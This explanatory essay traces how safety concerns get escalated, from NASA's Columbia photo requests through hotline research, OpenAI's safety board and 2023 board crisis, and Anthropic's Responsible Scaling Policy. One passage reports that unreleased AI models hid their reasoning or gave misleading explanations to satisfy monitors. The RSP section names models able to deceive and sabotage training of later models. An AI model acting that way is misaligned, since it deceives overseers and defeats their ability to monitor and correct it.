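Trustees and directors can act on a danger only if somebody tells them, and the people who notice it first are usually engineers several levels below them. An escalation process is supposed to get those engineers' concerns to the people who can act. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is one of the best-documented failures of escalation. Investigators recovered emails, logs and meeting transcripts from its last flight, so they could trace a request from the engineers who made it to the manager who stopped it.

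### Three requests for photographs

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air got in through the damaged edge and melted the wing from the inside. All seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), reconstructed what NASA did in the 16 days between launch and re-entry.

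Engineers who reviewed the launch film noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had caught a clear view of the impact. The US military could photograph a shuttle in orbit, and NASA staff asked for its help three times.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group reviewing the film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale phoned a Defense Department representative on 22 January |
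| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned another Defense Department office the same day |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team analysing the strike | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering department | Shack passed on word the next day that the programme was not seeking outside pictures |

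During a mission, a request like this was supposed to go through the engineering support room to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, and then to an officer in Mission Control. None of the three requests took that route. Rocha's group, the Debris Assessment Team, went through its own department, largely because mission managers had taken little part in its work. Under NASA's procedures the group should have been a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities, but nobody gave it that status. Managers therefore saw its request as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

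The team wanted pictures because its calculations were unreliable. Its model, Crater, predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's protective tiles. Engineers had validated Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam was about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in small tests and did not account for the tiles' tougher bottom layer. Rocha warned Shack that without better images the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

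On the morning of 22 January, Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, that he and Hale had contacted the military. Ham asked several senior colleagues whether any of them had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team wanted images. The board pointed out that she never asked the team, although it was the group analysing the strike.

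Ham thought that nothing could be done about any damage the pictures revealed, and that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments. She and other managers also said that earlier pictures had been poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to learn this.

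Ham also had reason to worry about the next launch. She was due to help manage it, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if foam turned out to be a serious unsolved problem. She had already told her boss that the argument for flying after an earlier foam strike "was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that the managers' concern about the foam was mostly about the schedule.

### Why the engineers stopped asking

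Rocha's team took Ham's cancellation as a reply to them, though it was not one. A manager had told Pam Madera, the other co-chair, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. To get the pictures, the team had to show that the damage was dangerous, which it could not do without the pictures.

Rocha wrote an email that called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and mentioned the posters around NASA telling staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a Mission Control representative offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse again without firm data. She and a colleague still took his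 concern to a flight director, who checked with another manager and declared it "a dead issue".

On 24 January the team presented its findings to a room so full that engineers stood in the hallway. An hour later the Mission Management Team heard a short spoken summary without the slides. Its members learned that there was a lot of uncertainty but no predicted burn-through, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

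By 27 January Rocha and several other engineers had told a manager they agreed that the strike did not endanger the flight, though most still wanted the pictures. If NASA had asked each of them to record an objection to the official conclusion, it might well have received none. They objected to the quality of the evidence, and the mission's procedures did not require anyone to act on that kind of objection.

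NASA's safety staff should have offered another route for raising concerns. They attended the meetings but challenged nothing, and the agency's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle managers when a colleague asked about obtaining pictures. The safety offices supporting the shuttle got most of their money from the shuttle programme. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but members of the Debris Assessment Team said they had expected ridicule if they pressed their concerns.

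Pictures of the damage might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle, Atlantis, could have reached Columbia in time. By working around the clock, staff could have had Atlantis ready on 10 February without skipping any tests, and Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February. The board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, when Ham cancelled the request for pictures.

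Page's request of 17 January therefore had the best chance of saving the crew. Hale agreed to look into it but did not call the military until five days later. By the time Rocha sent his request on the afternoon of 21 January, it was probably almost too late, although the rescue plan had a few days to spare. The delay may have done as much harm as the refusal.

The military, approached informally, had already begun to identify suitable cameras when NASA told it to stop, so it would probably have taken the pictures if Ham had done nothing. Managers' insistence on an official requirement changed the decision for the worse. The board criticised them for asking who wanted the photographs rather than whether the photographs were worth having.

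### An authority without a schedule to keep

The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, costs and safety requirements. The board recommended giving the technical requirements to an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which NASA headquarters would fund directly and which would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Unlike Rocha, who could only make requests, the authority could make binding decisions. It would set technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

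The board also recommended that the military photograph every shuttle in orbit and that crews inspect the heat shield early in every mission. These changes are simpler and may be more reliable, because they don't depend on a worried engineer persuading anyone. When shuttles flew again in 2005, crews inspected the heat shield on each flight. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a test that staff run before every release, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

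Columbia is one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. NASA had previously stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faults such as wiring malfunctions that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle. Engineers could therefore get managers to act when the danger was obvious. Foam had hit shuttles many times without destroying one, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

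### What company hotlines can show

Few failed warnings lead to an inquiry like Columbia's, so evidence about ordinary companies has to come from their own records. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the anonymized data covered about 15 years and came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies.

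The researchers judged how actively a system was used partly by how many reports it received and how much information those reports contained. Companies with more active systems faced fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, they also received fewer and smaller government fines. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

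Companies with more internal complaints get into less trouble. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that a busy hotline could mean misconduct is common, but a quiet one could mean employees think reporting is pointless. The number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them staff report. If one company has 100 problems and its staff report 10% of them, it receives 10 reports. If another has 50 problems and its staff report 60%, it receives 30. Judged by the number of reports, the second company looks three times worse, but it has half as many problems and knows about most of them.

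Some managers seem to misread the numbers this way. In an article published by NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers described executives whose stated goal was to receive no reports. A company can achieve that by not telling staff about the hotline or by making them uncomfortable using it. The researchers also cited a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) interpreted a high number of reports as a sign that management was trying to deal with problems before they became lawsuits.

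That interpretation is plausible, but the study does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The companies that used their systems more were also more profitable and had been in business longer. Competent managers might encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as better lawyers or training. No one randomly chose which companies would promote their hotlines, whereas the researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned auditors to factories. All the companies were customers of one vendor, which has an interest in the result.

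The study is even weaker evidence about safety decisions. Many hotline reports concern theft, harassment or financial manipulation, which senior managers usually have good reason to stop. But an engineer who objects to releasing an AI model may be objecting to the senior managers' own plan. At NASA, hundreds of people had received the video of the foam by email, so nobody there needed a hotline to learn about it.

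### OpenAI's exit agreements

At AI companies, the rules on what staff may say after they leave also affect their influence while they work there. Threatening to resign and explain why gives an employee some influence if she is free to explain.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that banned them for life from criticising the company. The agreements also banned them from mentioning the ban. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left without signing and expected to lose his shares.

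Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar terms. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban.

Altman also said that staff had already spent about a month correcting the paperwork. If so, OpenAI might have changed the terms for employees who left later even without the publicity. There is much less evidence that it had planned to release those who had already signed, so the press coverage probably led to their release.

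In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. OpenAI had announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors that March, and it published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024.

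Anonymity is harder to provide for this kind of concern than for a report of theft. Perhaps ten people know the result of a given test on an unreleased model, and a useful report has to describe that result, which narrows the possible authors to those few. An anonymous engineer also can't attend the meeting where managers discuss her report, so she can't correct a summary that leaves out the uncertainty. Rocha got a similar error corrected by emailing his managers that Ham had the mistaken impression that the analysis was finished, and a colleague told her at the next meeting that it was not.

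### Who has to be told, and who has to answer

California's SB 53 gives some AI staff rights that used to depend on company policy. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing covered employees for reporting certain dangers, or from using contracts to stop them. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager with authority over them or to a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. A catastrophic risk, broadly, is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

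The law therefore protects reports about dangers that may be legal. The 2024 letter had criticized the lack of such protection. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

Large developers must also have an internal process that lets covered employees report concerns anonymously. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

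Companies promise less in the reporting routes they set up themselves. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations of its *Preparedness Framework* but sets no deadline for telling the employee what it found. Anthropic has its own process for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Telling a manager creates no fixed duty. The attorney general has legal power over the company but does not have to tell an employee who reports a concern what happens next.

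Even SB 53's timetable is slow for a decision about a release. Columbia's whole flight, by comparison, lasted 16 days. If an employee at an AI developer reports a problem two weeks before a launch, the company could send her first update after customers have the model, and tell its directors two months after that, without breaking the law. The law sets only maximum delays, so a company could tell its directors the same day, but the law does not require it to postpone the launch while it investigates.

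### Staff who went public in 2026

In July 2026, AI staff published an open letter about the pace of AI development called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that also called for pacing the frontier. The letter may have influenced him, since he used the same phrase, but the Hugging Face break-in had given him a separate reason to worry.

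On 24 November the news site Axios published a more alarming account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

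According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

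An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, to allow for more security. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the Axios article included no executive's response to the specific charge about profits.

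Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and they are unlikely to have all invented the same debate. Senior people had also expressed similar worries under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment had posted in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Any employees among the sources who owned shares were speaking against their financial interest. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offer price before trading opened that day, though other news could explain the fall.

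Because the sources are anonymous, readers still lack much of what they would need to judge the account. Axios did not say how many sources worked at each company or how many had seen the tests themselves, and some of the people it spoke to about the debates worked at neither company. The two dozen people who agreed to talk may also be more worried than their colleagues, so the article is weak evidence of how common the view is. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for the public to hear directly from the employees, which would let others question them.

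The article also does not establish whether the sources first used the companies' own channels. If they did, and managers dismissed their concerns, the article would be evidence that those channels failed. If they did not, they may have distrusted the channels, or seen no need to formally report a disagreement that everyone at work already knew about.

### Looking for a private objection that worked

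There is no publicly documented case in which a concern raised through one of these channels changed an AI company's decision to train or release a model before outsiders heard about it. Google withdrew from Project Maven after a staff petition had reached the newspapers. In 2023, complaints by OpenAI executives led the company's directors to act before the public knew of them, but the directors acted against the chief executive, and not to change a decision about a model.

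The pre-training delay that Anthropic mentioned to Axios is a possible case of escalation. A security engineer may have asked for it, or senior managers may have planned it from the start, and the spokesperson did not say which. Anthropic announced a later delay on 30 November, six days after the Axios article. Staff may have been pressing for that delay for weeks, but by then the company also had to consider how a launch would look.

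Successful objections are less likely than failed ones to become public, because an engineer whose objection succeeds has no reason to call a reporter. Companies, however, have a reason to publicise them. Both companies had just been accused of ignoring their staff, and an example of an employee's warning stopping a launch would have been a strong answer, even with the names removed. Neither of the replies Axios quoted included one.

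SB 53 may eventually produce better evidence. The reports and responses that companies must now share with their directors should show what an employee warned about and what the company did next. Companies don't have to publish these records, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make some of them public.

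## OpenAI's release board and its directors, 2022 to 2023

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of the company's internal disputes public. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued the company, Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sworn testimony is better evidence than anonymous interviews, but the lawyers chose the questions, and two of the main witnesses now run AI companies. The testimony bears on two bodies that could have restrained OpenAI's releases, a safety board it shared with Microsoft and its own board of directors.

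### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built the models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public. In 2021 they set up the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review models before release. Microsoft described the process in a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a DSB review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", such as use in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Staff documented how they had identified, measured and dealt with risks, including any adversarial tests and outside evaluations. The DSB then reviewed these documents and the model's capabilities. Microsoft later ran a separate safety review of the finished product. Microsoft said that several frontier models,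 including GPT-4, had gone through the DSB.

The public knows little about who sat on the DSB or how its members made decisions. If they were employees of the two companies, the review was not independent, though each company would have had some reason to object when the other cut corners. People at OpenAI seem to have regarded the DSB's approval as mandatory, which would make the DSB stronger than today's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can reject. But the DSB could review a model only if somebody submitted it.

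### The Bing test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and without clearance from the DSB. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises this account from an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and reviewed internal documents.

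Older evidence indicates that a test took place. Futurism reported in 2023 that testers in India had been complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum by late November 2022, more than two months before its Western launch. A Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm that the company had been testing it. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* noted that Microsoft had not disclosed this at first. These reports do not establish whether the DSB had approved the test, and the main evidence on that question is still the magazine's sources.

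OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the magazine's account of how an employee took Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the episode was "completely ignored". (This passage calls the system an early version of ChatGPT, so the accounts do not quite agree on what Microsoft tested.)

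If the reporting is right, the DSB had no effect on Microsoft's decision. Microsoft already had the model, so it could bypass the DSB by not asking. The test could still have helped a later review, because the Indian complaints resembled the problems that Western users found after the launch in February 2023, when the chatbot gave false, sullen and insulting answers. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023). Microsoft went ahead anyway, then restricted the chatbot's answers after users published the results. Microsoft's policy paper lists a limit on conversation length among its safeguards, but the company probably added that limit more because of the bad publicity than because of either company's review.

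### Disputed approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Two other disputes concern what Altman told colleagues about the DSB. In late 2022 he allegedly told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. This public account dates from more than three years after the event and comes from Farrow's summary of his reporting, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

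Altman answered the article in a blog post on 11 April 2026. He acknowledged mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute with his board, according to AI Directory. That is not an admission that he misreported an approval. He may have heard that the panel had approved part of the package and overstated what it had approved. Either way, Toner's request was an easy check to make, and it worked because there were records to ask for. It is less clear whether OpenAI then held back any of the features.

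The claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is better supported. In May 2026 jurors watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, according to TechYes (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that she could have been prosecuted for perjury if she lied.

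Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made the same accusation in a 2023 memo to other directors. He was much less sure of it when lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that the screenshots in that part of the memo all came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but had only "secondhand knowledge". He did not withdraw the accusation, and said he had since learned no facts that changed his view.

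The memo and the testimony therefore both rest on Murati's word. She now runs another AI company, but she backed Altman's return in 2023, so she is not simply hostile to him. Kwon would know best whether the legal department had exempted the model.

These two depositions also do not establish whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. If it did, the reason may be that Murati decided to check with Kwon. If it did not, a mistaken or false report of a lawyer's opinion may have been enough to avoid the review. Google's 2026 dispute over Deep Think was also about whether a new version of an existing model needed its own evaluation. If OpenAI had required every exemption to be in writing and signed by the general counsel, it would have been easy to check what Altman said.

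### The power to dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI's directors had more power than the DSB. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to the original mission of building AI safely for the benefit of humanity (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). They could dismiss the chief executive without investors' consent, even though Microsoft had invested $13 billion. In November 2023 the six directors were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for the company, and Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who did not.

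Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. Replacing him had not seemed feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

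Most of the directors' complaints were about what Altman had told them or left out. They learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley testified to concerns that Altman was not open enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The same article says Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety practices. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

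On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. It said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board (quoted in Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). It gave no examples, so employees and investors had to decide whom to support without knowing the case against him.

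### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

Brockman quit the same day. McCauley and other directors heard reports that he and Altman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman, and Microsoft soon announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them there.

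Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. They could go together without losing their income, and Microsoft would keep most of the people whose work it had funded. The directors would be left running a company with hardly any employees. Many employees also had valuable shares to protect.

Not everyone who signed thought the board had been wrong about Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft. She expected Microsoft to be even less devoted to safety, according to Sarkari Forms. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed and had not been worried about losing his own shares.

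Murati changed sides less publicly. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the dismissal. Murati became interim chief executive and privately supported the board's decision while also talking with Altman about his possible return. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports her later explanation that she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an executive from outside the company.

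Over that weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

At a meeting with the board, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense for a nonprofit whose duty is to humanity rather than to its own survival, and Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree. But it gave employees little reason to trust the directors with their jobs.

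On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and only D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### The law firm's review

The departing directors had asked for an investigation. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it on 8 December 2023. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024.

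WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the public statement of 17 November had accurately described the board's reasons. The directors had believed dismissing Altman would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

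The firm also found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. This finding is largely compatible with the evidence about the India test and the disputed approvals. The directors complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and some of what he told them concerned safety reviews. But no dangerous model prompted the dismissal, and Murati called her own criticism of Altman "completely management related". Although the dismissal was not itself a safety decision, it tested the authority that the directors would have needed to enforce one.

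Outsiders cannot check how far WilmerHale looked into those safety reviews, because OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. The choice of people to oversee the review is also a problem because, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman texted Nadella during the negotiations to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor to handle the investigation. Gujarat's factories also chose their own auditors, which led to inaccurate reports.

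thezvi, drawing on the same article, calls the investigation "mostly fake". This goes too far, since several of the findings suited the former directors, and Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But even some members of the current board told the magazine that questions about the report might make another investigation necessary. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this a lie.

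The new board strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up the staff hotline. In May 2024 it added a Safety and Security Committee, whose first members, according to OpenAI (2024), included Altman.

### Too few allies, or a badly used power

On one reading, the directors failed because they lacked information and allies. They depended on Altman for news of the company, and he had not told them about the launch of ChatGPT or the India test. Their two best-informed sources inside OpenAI both ended up supporting his return, and OpenAI's largest investor could offer every employee a job. This reading also makes sense of Sutskever's secrecy, since he had good reason not to announce an inquiry if he expected Altman to shut it down.

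On the other reading, the directors had all the legal power they needed and used it carelessly. WilmerHale's findings about the timetable and the missing inquiry support this, as does Sutskever's statement that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. His memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not contact Kwon or the others whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He also seriously misjudged the employees, whose jobs and savings depended on the company, when he expected them not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal.

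The directors handled the dismissal badly, but better evidence alone would probably not have saved it. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman as well as anyone, and they changed sides because they feared the company would collapse. To prevent a collapse, the board would have needed a successor the staff accepted and some assurance that Microsoft would not hire everyone who left. Asking for either in advance would have risked alerting Altman. A slower and more open process might have won over more employees, but it would have given him more time to organise against the board.

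Postponing a model would have been a much smaller step than firing the chief executive. Employees would have kept their jobs and their chief executive, so they would have had less reason to revolt, and Microsoft would have had less to offer them. The events of November 2023 are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's directors could not have stopped a release. Their lack of information was the bigger obstacle. They had the authority to stop the launch of ChatGPT, but they learned about it only after it was public.

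## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out who has to approve a model and when the board has to hear about it. Anthropic published it on 19 September 2023, the first company to release such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. By July 2026 the policy had gone through nine versions, and several of the changes came shortly before a rule would have applied.

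The first version borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg article, describes the two levels that have mattered most. A model at AI Safety Level 2 can give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. A Level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) later summarized the company's commitment as a pledge not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model or wait.

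### The thresholds in the 2026 version

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage;
- standing in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- having enough access, independence and skill at deception to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models;
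- automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, above all AI itself.

Anthropic counts its threshold for AI research as met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 81 times, so progress has doubled when one year brings about that much. Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily double the speed of progress.

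For each threshold, the policy describes what Anthropic plans to do and, in a separate column, what every developer should do. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer have security strong enough to keep the best-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations for all developers unilaterally. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work, and regular tests of its models' behaviour.

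Anthropic sets many of the details in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its bioweapons filters at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether the system met the goal.

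### Who approves a model and who hears about a breach

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and its riskiest internal ones. Its own specialists draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

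The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models would create much of the same risk anyway. Requiring a second decision here is sensible, since a company under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive. But the chief executive and the officer decide the report's final contents before it goes to the board, so they have considerable influence over whether the argument appears to play a major role.

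The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a founder, so both people who approve a model would gain a lot financially if Anthropic grew. The policy bars outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company but has no such rule for the officer or the chief executive.

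Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A board member can receive complaints about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter. It tells the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

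This route covers only breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks a release is dangerous but permitted cannot use it. She may still have some influence, because at least 200 employees see each unredacted Risk Report and can object to it. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### The breaches Anthropic reported itself

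In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic published a list of cases in which it had not met the letter of the rules. It judged that every case posed minimal risk.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous passage |
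| Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason in writing | Began to track these gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to show the required safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates |

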